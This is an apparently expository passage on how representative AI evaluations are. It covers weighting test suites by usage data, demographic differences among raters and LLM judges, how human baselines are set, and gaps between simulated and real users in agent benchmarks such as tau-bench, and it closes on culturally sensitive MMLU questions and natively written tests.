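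But AI use has no single natural unit of measurement. Anthropic found that producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, while a typical session for the same purpose in Claude Code, its coding agent, has one human prompt. If an evaluator counts prompts, the article written in chat gets 13 times as much weight as the one written in Claude Code. Counting sessions gives them equal weight, and neither method measures how much the article mattered to its writer.

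What people use AI for also depends on what systems already do well. The share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media grew after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. A suite weighted by the previous month's use would have given little weight to image generation, though people wanted it once it worked. The same process could hurt speakers of poorly supported languages. If Yoruba speakers get bad answers and give up, Yoruba's share of use falls, and a suite weighted by use then gives developers less reason to improve support for Yoruba. Nobody in these studies measured whether this happens.

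Access affects the shares too. In September 2026 about three quarters of requests on ChatGPT's free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a low-cost plan. If OpenAI changed its prices or limits, the mix of requests could shift even if people's needs stayed the same.

Frequency of use is the wrong basis for choosing tests of dangerous capabilities. If one request in ten million were for help with a biological weapon, a suite that matched actual use would need ten million items to include one such request, yet a single successful attempt could kill many people. Evaluators therefore have to consider severity as well as frequency, whichever harms they think should come first.

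Published usage data would not reveal such requests. To protect privacy, OpenAI withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer weighted requests from a monthly sample of one million. That threshold is 0.01% of the sample, and 0.01% of ChatGPT's messages in June 2025 was about 260,000 a day. The rule applies to each published figure separately, so it hides more about countries with few users.

Frequent use also doesn't show that a task is important. Anthropic compared what researchers use Claude for with what they consider important to their results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, but scientists ranked developing ideas and gathering data as more important. They may use Claude less for those activities because it helps less with them or because they prefer to do them themselves,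 and the session counts don't show which.

Interviewers can ask people directly what they need. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* collected hopes and fears from people in 159 countries and 70 languages. All of them already used Claude, so the interviews missed people who cannot afford it, have no internet connection or gave up on it. They were also unlikely to reach someone whose only contact with AI is a program that rejects a loan application. To find out what these people need from a test, researchers would need to survey the whole population or work with the communities concerned.

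An outside evaluator who wanted to weight a suite by use would also need help from the developers whose models the suite ranks, and those companies have an interest in the scores. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most data on real use, and that public datasets lean towards casual conversations. In Anthropic's pilot project, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's use and analysed the results, but Anthropic collected the data.

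## Asking other people to label the same items

A benchmark can cover everything people ask of a chatbot and still have an answer key that many of them would reject. This is most likely when items require judgment, such as deciding whether a comment is hate speech, because the key then records the opinions of particular raters. Many benchmarks do not describe their raters, so researchers ask new people to label the same items.

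Researchers recruit raters from several groups and give them instructions close to the original ones. They average each group's labels on each item and calculate how closely these averages follow the answer key. The usual measure is Pearson's r, which is 1 when the averages rise and fall exactly in line with the key and 0 when there is no linear relationship. It ignores constant differences, so a group that judged every item one point more harshly than the key would still have an r of 1. Researchers can also replace the key with a model's labels to see which groups' averages follow those labels most closely.

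### NLPositionality

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) established this design with 300 items from each of two datasets. Volunteers rated how acceptable actions from Social Chemistry were, such as "telling a woman what to do", and judged whether statements from Dynahate were hate speech. In total, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries supplied 16,299 labels. The researchers favoured items likely to divide opinion, so disagreement was probably greater than it would be on typical items.

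| Group | Social Chemistry: labels | Social Chemistry: r | Dynahate: labels | Dynahate: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in an English-speaking country | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
| Lived longest in an African or Islamic country | 316 | 0.54 | 234 | 0.39 |
| Lived longest in Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 65 | 0.39 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 3,622 | 0.70 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 1,020 | 0.46 |
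| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 1,831 | 0.69 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 287 | 0.56 |

College-educated people and people in their twenties also had high agreement with both keys. Non-binary people agreed with the keys less than men and women did. Santy and colleagues point out that the groups with high agreement resemble the people who labelled the datasets. Social Chemistry's raters, for example, were largely White, college-educated American women. But many of those raters were in their thirties, and volunteers in their thirties agreed with the key less (0.66) than those in their twenties (0.74).

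The results for models were less uniform. On social acceptability, GPT-4 agreed equally well (0.74) with people from English-speaking countries and people from the study's "Confucian" group of countries. Perspective API, the tool for scoring toxic language, agreed least with White raters (0.29) and most with Pacific Islanders and Native Australians (0.65), though that last group supplied only 27 labels.

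### Volunteers and group sizes

The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. Afterwards they could compare their answers with those of an AI system and of people like them. This approach costs little and reaches more countries than Mechanical Turk, where most workers are in the United States or India. But it selects for people who have internet access, read English and enjoy this kind of experiment. Peruvians who fit that description may be more like American students than most Peruvians are, in which case the real gaps between countries are wider than the measured ones.

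The uneven group sizes have the opposite effect. An average of many labels contains less random variation than a single label, so it tends to follow the key more closely. If r₁ is a typical rater's correlation with the key and ρ is the typical correlation between two raters, the average of n raters has a correlation of

r_n = r₁ √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

Suppose r₁ is 0.55 and ρ is 0.5 in every group, so that people everywhere agree with the key equally well. On Social Chemistry, people from English-speaking countries gave about 28 labels per item, which produces a correlation of 0.76. People from Latin America gave slightly less than one label per item, which leaves their correlation at 0.55. The published figures are 0.76 and 0.45, so group size alone could account for about two thirds of the gap.

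The gap between native English speakers and others is harder to explain by the number of labels. Native speakers gave about 24 labels per item and others gave about 7. Under the same assumptions, their correlations would be 0.76 and 0.73, but the published figure for people with other native languages is 0.62. Small groups also did not always have low agreement. People from the Baltic countries gave only 140 labels on Social Chemistry, and their correlation was 0.73.

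The study's significance tests check whether each group's correlation differs from zero, not whether two groups' correlations differ from each other, so they don't show which gaps between groups are real.

### More raters for each item

Later datasets have more balanced groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one set, each of the 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. In the other, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. By comparison, most labelling projects use three to five raters per item.

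The smaller set is better for comparing groups, because everyone rated the same conversations. After the researchers removed 19 people for careless work, 104 remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. Each group supplied thousands of ratings, but the groups are still small enough that a few unusually strict raters could shift a group's average on every conversation.

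Safety specialists at the company had also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Using the crowd's labels instead of the specialists' would therefore cut the share of conversations counted as unsafe by 26 percentage points. The specialists may have known the company's rules better or had a lower threshold for concern, but it isn't possible to tell which from the labels alone.

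*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) had many more raters, 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated how offensive 40 social media comments were, from a set of 4,554. The researchers set quotas for region, gender and age, and removed anyone who failed a check with obviously harmless comments. All the comments were in English and all the raters reported reading English well, so the study shares one of NLPositionality's limits.

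Raters in most regions agreed with each other more than they agreed with outsiders. The ratio of inside to outside agreement was 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 in North America, but 1.00 (no difference) in the region around China. Agreement was low everywhere, reaching only 0.14 even in the most cohesive regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Davani and colleagues also list comments on which the regions' majority votes conflicted. In one, the commenter asks whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in each of the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions found it offensive, but most in each of the other four did not. Such examples are weak evidence of cultural difference, and the regional differences across the whole dataset are better evidence, because the study guaranteed only three raters per region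 for each comment. If every rater had decided by coin toss, the eight regional majorities would have split four against four 27% of the time.

### Which raters current models agree with

Developers now often use language models in place of human raters, so how closely a model agrees with different groups can directly affect scores. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared how 23 open-weight models and 971 people rated the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of 7,210 English texts on a five-point scale.

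This study compared whole distributions of answers, because two groups can have the same average when one chooses the middle of the scale and the other splits between its ends. Let P_k be the share of the model's probability on options 1 to k, and Q_k the share of the group's answers on the same options. The similarity score is

s = 1 − ¼ Σ |P_k − Q_k|, with k running from 1 to 4.

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

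Every model trained to follow instructions matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than less educated ones. The average gap between White and Black raters in these models was 0.047, equivalent to moving 19% (0.047 × 4) of the model's probability one step along the scale. Gaps between men and women were below 0.01. The order of the racial groups stayed the same in these models when Occhipinti and colleagues allowed for differences in the number of raters, so group size alone does not explain it. Telling such a model to judge offensiveness as a Black rater made the match with Black raters worse.

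These models have at most 70 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial systems could behave differently. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tested two older commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, against about 220,000 labels from five datasets, including NLPositionality's. Both models agreed less with Black raters than with White raters in all five datasets. No other gap was consistent. The models agreed more with women in four datasets but more with men in the fifth. This inconsistency helps explain why earlier studies of single datasets contradicted each other.

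A panel of several judging models may be less varied than a human panel. *StereoTales* (2026) compared human and model ratings of how harmful stereotypes are, using a five-point scale. The standard deviation of ratings for the same stereotype averaged 1.00 among people and 0.61 among models. Compared with people, the models rated stereotypes about social class and ideology as less harmful and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement between judging models about safety in several languages.

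Researchers often check a judging model by combining several people's labels into one and counting how often the model matches it, which can hide these problems. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this method can make models look as good as or better than human raters on items people disagree about. When the comparison used a matched human baseline, people did better than the models overall on all three benchmarks.

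### How little a rater's group explains

A rater's demographic details are a poor guide to their labels, even though group differences appear regularly. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variation in ratings such details explain. In NLPositionality's data, they explained 0.5% of the variation on social acceptability and 1.7% on hate speech. The highest figure for any of the ten rating tasks was 10.6%, in a dataset that also recorded raters' attitudes and behaviour. By comparison, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

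Most of the variation in labels that researchers can explain comes from differences between the texts. In a study of labels for sexism, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributed 92% of the variation to differences between tweets. Raters' ethnicity had a significant effect, but their gender and age did not. Some of the remaining variation comes from raters being inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite research in which people contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time, and no description of a rater could predict those changes.

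In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 labels of toxic comments from 5,002 Americans to test whether demographic details help a program predict individual labels. Their basic program learned each rater's habits from that person's earlier labels. A second version added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third used the same components but assigned people to groups at random. The real groups were no more useful than the random ones. The three versions had accuracy scores of 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 out of 100 for men, and 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women.

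This experiment had an important limit, because the program was given each person's labels for other comments. Someone's gender may add nothing to that record but still help predict the labels of a new rater. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested predictions for new raters. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets with 147,297 labels and gave it each rater's age, gender, race and education. These details improved predictions for raters whose other labels were in the training data, though an identification number for each rater improved them much more. For new raters, the details hardly helped.

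The researchers found out why by separating raters with unusual combinations of traits from raters with common ones. Almost all the gains were among raters whose combination was unique in the data. The model had apparently used the combination to identify each of these raters and learned their individual habits, without learning how age or race relates to ratings.

Neither experiment shows that groups have the same views. Llama 3 might have missed a real pattern, especially in the safety dataset, which had only 104 raters. Hu and Collier's calculation could also miss differences that appear only on certain texts, because it adds up the effects of a rater's traits and ignores what the text is about. If Christians rated insults to Christianity higher than other people did, and rated other insults lower, their average might be the same as everyone else's. *Who and What?* (2026), a reanalysis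 of D3CODE, found that such combinations of rater and text matter. It split the raters into two halves and looked for effects that appeared in both. Only one rater characteristic, how much people valued caring for others, had such an effect by itself, but about 40% of the effects found in both halves combined a rater characteristic with a feature of the text.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring something about an individual from a group average. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example of research in which White raters were, on average, more likely to label African American English as toxic. This does not mean that any particular White rater would do so.

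Suppose two groups of equal size rate how offensive a comment is on a 100-point scale. Their average ratings are 55 and 45, and the standard deviation within each group is 25. Each group's average is 5 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between groups is 5², or 25. The variance within groups is 25², or 625. Group membership therefore explains 25 / (25 + 625), or about 4%, of the total variance.

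If we pick one person at random from each group, the difference between their ratings averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of √(625 + 625), or about 35. The person from the higher-rating group gives the higher rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Knowing someone's group reduces the typical error in guessing their rating only from 25.5 points to 25.

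Real gaps can be this size or smaller. In the data that Occhipinti and colleagues used, when offensiveness scores are converted to a 100-point scale, Black raters' scores were 5.2 points above the overall average, White raters' were 1.8 points below it, and women's were 0.3 points above it.

### When a group difference changes the answer key

An answer key usually depends on an average or a majority vote, and a difference between groups affects that result more than it affects individual ratings. Adding raters cancels out most of the individual variation but leaves the difference between groups. In the example above, suppose the key labels the comment offensive if most raters score it above 50. About 58% of the higher group would score it above 50, compared with 42% of the lower group. A panel of three people from the higher group would label the comment offensive 62% of the time. A panel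 of 101 would do so about 95% of the time if it came from the higher group and about 5% of the time if it came from the lower group.

A demographically proportional panel would not remove the problem. If the lower-scoring group made up 80% of the population, about 45% of a large proportional panel would score the comment above 50, so the key would list it as inoffensive. Most of the smaller group would disagree with that label on every such comment. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues object to majority votes partly for this reason in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024).

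The same 10-point gap would not change the label if the averages were 85 and 75, because both groups would call the comment offensive. A group difference matters to an answer key with two labels when the groups' averages fall on opposite sides of the threshold, or so close to it that the label depends on which raters were chosen. Such items are probably rare in a test of clear-cut cases and common in one made from disputed comments. They may also be concentrated in certain subjects. In D3CODE, the regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. If a test has few such comments, its key could be accurate overall but unreliable for the people those comments describe.

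When the label depends on the choice of raters, the evaluator needs a reason to prefer some raters to others. Davani and colleagues decline to treat any region's labels as more correct, which seems right for matters of taste or manners. But sometimes one group knows more. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a rater far from the average is statistically biased but may understand the context better than the others. An Indian reader will recognize "presstitute" as an insult to journalists, while a panel of Americans might unanimously label it harmless.

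Demographic categories are only a rough way to find people who know the community an item comes from. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that labelled Twitter images from young people involved with gangs in Chicago, to detect signs of coming violence. People with ties to those communities gave significantly different labels from graduate students in social work who had trained for the task. A quota for age and race could have filled the panel with people who had no such ties.

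Another reason to give a group's answers more weight is that mistakes affect its members directly. If a filter deletes harmless posts in African American English, the people who write that way lose their posts, whatever the average rater thinks of the posts. An evaluator can keep each rater's label and calculate a separate answer key for the affected group, provided that enough raters from that group label every item. This doesn't assume that the group's members all agree, since the key would average their labels, which often differ.

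## Baseline participants and simulated users

Besides the raters who decide which answers count as correct, some people take the same test as the AI system, and their score becomes the human baseline. Others use the system in a trial so that researchers can see what it helps them do. Because trials are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly replace these people with simulated users, language models that play the part of a person.

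### Who sets the human level

Experts score far higher than non-experts on both MMLU and GPQA. A model that scored 50% on either test would score above the non-experts and below the experts, so anyone claiming that it has reached human level has to say which group they mean.

Many benchmark reports give readers too little information to check such a claim. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score but not how many people it was based on, so at most 21 gave both. The audit recorded headcounts and test conditions but not participants' backgrounds, so even fewer reports may properly describe their participants.

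Test conditions can also change the human baseline. Kang and colleagues had 100 people answer questions from ten of these benchmarks online. People got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second.

The gap was much larger on V*, a test of finding small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but participants in the new study scored 60.6%, even though they had fewer answer options. They saw the images at a fixed size, which probably made some details too small to see. Whether a model beats people on V* may therefore depend on whether the people could zoom in.

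The way researchers combine people's answers also affects the human baseline. Suppose five people each get 70% of the questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 70%, but their majority vote would be right about 84% of the time.

*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) gives an unusually clear human baseline for a psychiatry test. The participants were 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, who had completed formal training in psychiatry. Six students answered each of the 1,737 questions, about 35 questions per student, and the baseline is the average share of correct answers. A model that scores higher has outperformed these students, but not necessarily psychiatrists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for this kind of detail from developers,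 including participants' qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them and which resources they could use.

### Choosing participants to match a threat

Some trials concern people whom researchers can't recruit. A study of whether AI could help an inexperienced attacker, for instance, needs harmless volunteers who resemble the attacker in the ways that matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used 153 novices with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Experts would have been a poor substitute because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask better follow-up questions. Access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many novices completed the core tasks.

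The volunteers matched the population of concern in their lack of practical experience, but less closely in other respects. Hong and colleagues recruited them around Boston. Of the volunteers, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. All needed enough English to follow written protocols and had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their knowledge of biology may have made them more capable than a typical novice, but someone with a malicious goal might be more determined than a paid volunteer. It is therefore hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the help an attacker would get.

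The researchers checked whether the effect of AI depended on volunteers' earlier experience with biology or AI, or on their reasoning ability. They found no sign that it did, but could check only one task because too few people completed the others.

### Models that play customers

τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, relies on simulated users. A language model receives written instructions, such as to return part of an order, and plays the customer in a chat. The agent looks up the order, follows the shop's rules and changes the records. A program then checks whether the database has ended up in the correct state.

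Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

Simulated customers made the work easier by volunteering information and staying cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% used polite language, compared with 15.3% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

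The figure for human participants is also limited, because they were acting out instructions about an imaginary order or flight. Someone trying to recover their own money might be more persistent or angrier. Most participants were English speakers in the United States.

### Differences by dialect, age and country

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they first ran each one five times with a simulated customer, then picked three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

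Their calibration error measures how far the results with people differ from the simulated ones:

E = Σ w_i |h_i − m_i|

Here h_i is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at level i, m_i is its success rate with the simulated customer, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that level. An error of zero means the simulation predicted the success rate correctly at every level.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
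|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
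| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, with a calibration error of 11.7 points. These errors nearly cancel out in the averages. The simulated success rate averages 50% across the six levels, compared with 50.6% for the speakers, so comparing averages alone would make the simulation look nearly perfect.

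The agent did significantly worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, even after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The American comparison can't separate dialect from race, because one group was entirely White and the other entirely Black. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, about half the usual number.

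The calibration errors are probably overestimated for every group. With about 40 people doing four tasks each, chance alone would produce an error of about 5 points even if the simulation were perfect. Task selection also inflates the errors. The agent may have been partly unlucky on a task it failed five times out of five, so a fresh set of simulated runs would probably have gone better too. But these problems affect both dialect groups about equally, so they are unlikely to explain the 8.6-point difference between the groups' errors.

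Simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of the failures with people, which more often began with a misunderstanding or an incomplete request.

### Misportrayal and flattening

One possible remedy is to tell a model what kind of person to play. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023. The questions included what it is like to be a woman in American society. Some participants answered for their own group, while others imagined how a member of another group would answer. The researchers then measured which set of answers the models' answers resembled more.

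For several identities, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. Six measures on each of four models gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about being unable to see the crowds at the border.

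Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal and trace it to training data. Online text rarely identifies its author's group, and text that names a group often comes from people outside it. Consistent with this, giving a model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. They found no misportrayal when models judged whether messages were toxic, a task on which the assigned identity made little difference.

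The models' answers also varied much less within each group than people's did. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. The simulated non-binary participants often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants described using several sets of pronouns or disagreeing about who counts as non-binary. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

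Wang and colleagues argue that flattening will persist because training rewards models for producing likely text. This explanation is incomplete, since a model that predicted text perfectly would give rare answers as often as people do. They also suggest that alignment made the GPT models' answers especially flat. Newer models could therefore flatten more or less, depending on how developers train them.

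Simulating participants one at a time doesn't necessarily restore the variety of real people's responses. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared real and simulated participants in tests of where people first click on a screen. In 96% of tasks, simulating participants individually produced a click distribution further from the real one than simulating the whole population at once.

Flattening weakens a test because 100 simulated older customers who all write alike reveal little more than one would. The evaluator may report a narrow margin of error even though the test covered only a small part of how older people behave.

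### Right answers in the wrong combinations

Even a simulation with the right amount of variety can combine answers wrongly. A question's marginal distribution is the share of people who choose each answer. The joint distribution of two questions is the share who give each combination of answers.

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 customers whether they have their order number at hand and whether they find it easy to write in English. Half say yes to each question, and the simulation matches both results exactly.

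| Order number at hand | Writing in English is easy | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 25 |
| No | No | 40 | 25 |

Suppose the agent can handle either difficulty alone but fails when a customer has both. It would fail 40 of the real customers but only 25 of the simulated ones. Checking the two questions separately would not reveal the problem.

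Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for this kind of error using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values. They compared two ways of making a small language model represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They either instructed the model to answer as a group member or used OpinionGPT, a version of the model further trained on posts from Reddit forums associated with each group.

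OpinionGPT matched the survey's distribution of answers to each question better than the instructed model did for eight of the ten groups. Its answers were often more varied than people's, so flattening isn't inevitable. But it was worse at reproducing which answers went together. The researchers compared how strongly each pair of questions correlated in the survey and in the simulations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the instructed model 0.16, while two random halves of the survey data scored 0.999.

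The low scores are more informative than the difference between the two methods. OpinionGPT did slightly better on another measure, the typical size of the errors in the correlations (0.638 against 0.679). The correlations also compare the average answers of the ten groups, not the answers of individuals. Williams and colleagues generated every simulated answer separately, so their simulation contained no individuals with a full set of answers to compare.

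A model can similarly attribute answers to the wrong group. In a hypothetical case from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps these percentages is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group but still reproduces the overall 50–50 split.

### The case for simulation

Simulated users are cheap, and an evaluator can run them again whenever a developer changes an agent. Evaluators can also use them in situations that would endanger or distress volunteers. Medical schools already pay actors to play patients so that students can practise without putting real patients at risk. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) notes that these actors are expensive to recruit and train, while virtual patients are available whenever students need them. Wang and colleagues, despite their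 criticisms, accept that simulation may be justified for pilot studies, for studies that would otherwise cost too much, and for material that could upset participants.

A simulator's low cost does not make up for its bias, because running more conversations reduces only random error. In the τ-bench comparison, the simulator that gave the highest success rate overestimated the agent's performance by 14 points, and more runs would not change that. A random sample of n conversations with people has a typical error of √(0.636 × 0.364 / n), which is about 14 points with only 12 conversations.

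A simulator that overrates agents can still rank them correctly if it overrates them all equally. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this with six simulators and nine agents, using 351 sessions in which real users had worked with agents on projects such as apps and games. The best simulator's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with a ranking based on real users' reactions. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. That may be good enough to discard a clearly bad agent, but not to choose between two agents of similar quality. The users wrote in 23 languages, and an overall correlation doesn't show whether the simulators worked equally well in each.

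Dedicated training may improve simulators. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), ratings from purpose-trained simulators followed people's ratings of 909 conversations more closely than did ratings from models that had only received instructions.

### What validation would require

Evaluators should validate a simulator for the specific conclusion it will support. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulated users and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Evaluators can then report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same with the human results. They should check the simulator against people whose conversations were not used to shape it.

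To claim that an agent works for older customers or for speakers of a certain dialect, a developer has to include enough of them in the human check to measure the error for that group. The evaluator should also compare how much behaviour varies within each group and which difficulties occur together. The remaining error has to be smaller than the difference the test is meant to detect. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, so a 5-point lead measured with a single simulator would mean little.

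Checks on simulated users also need testing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Four existing sets of checks caught at most six faults, and none caught the favouritism. The team's own checks caught all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults.

Simulated users are hardest to validate in the dangerous situations where simulation is most attractive, because researchers can't ethically collect the human conversations they would need for comparison. These simulations can still reveal faults, such as an agent giving dangerous advice in response to messages that a real person in crisis could plausibly have written. A good result is weaker evidence, because real people in crisis may write things that the simulator never would.

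## Scoring the same models on different populations' tests

Researchers can find out whether a more representative test would lead to a different conclusion by giving the same models two sets of items, each suited to a different population, and comparing the results. The comparison would show whether real models switch rank as they do in the invented two-region example.

Scores and ranks are useful for different decisions. A company choosing between two models for customers in Sweden needs to know which one ranks higher there. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough for Sweden needs its score. If every model scores ten points lower in Swedish, the ranking is unchanged and so is the company's choice, but the regulator's decision may change.

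### Culturally sensitive questions in MMLU

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, examined how far rankings on MMLU depend on questions that require knowledge of a particular culture. They drew 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and 200 annotators reviewed them in English. At least three annotators read each question and tagged it if it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators chose the same tag, and as culturally agnostic otherwise.

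By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. Among the questions with a single regional tag, 64.5% required knowledge of North America and 20.4% knowledge of Europe, or 84.9% together. The 28% figure weights every subject equally, although some subjects have many more questions than others in the full test. The 792 questions include all 50 sampled moral scenarios, because their instructions specify moral standards in the US.

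Singh and colleagues then assembled versions of MMLU in 42 languages, using professional translators, volunteers and Google Translate. In each language they ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on the agnostic questions and on the sensitive ones. Compared with the whole sample, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. The models moved 3.7 and 7.3 places respectively, which appear to be totals for all 14. If so, the average model moved only about half a place on the sensitive questions. The largest single move was five places, in Malagasy.

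The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so only the pattern still matters. But it has explanations other than culture. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to be closer to the overall ranking. A random set of 792 questions would also have changed the ranking more than a random set of 2,058.

The two sets also cover different subjects. Humanities make up 55.8% of the sensitive questions and 10.1% of the agnostic ones, while science, technology and mathematics make up 2.9% of the sensitive questions and 45.0% of the agnostic ones. A model that is relatively good at history and weak at physics would do relatively well on the sensitive questions regardless of what it knew about other cultures. The models scored higher on the sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to this difference in subjects.

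*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows how much the choice of subject can affect model rankings. It sorted questions from dozens of benchmarks by subject and by whether they were culturally specific, then ranked 15 open-weight models in each category. The order of 29.5% of model pairs differed between science questions and questions about art and sports. A typical model's best and worst ranks were five places apart across the six subjects, but two places apart between culturally specific and general questions. Part of that difference arises because ranks have more chances to vary across six categories than across two.

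### Exams and quizzes from the countries themselves

Global MMLU's sensitive questions are mostly about the United States and Europe in every language, so they can't show how models would rank on questions that Yoruba speakers, for example, wrote about their own lives.

In the newest comparison with natively written tests, *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) gave 29 models both machine-translated MMLU questions and native tests in Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The native tests included school exams, Denmark's citizenship test and quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster.

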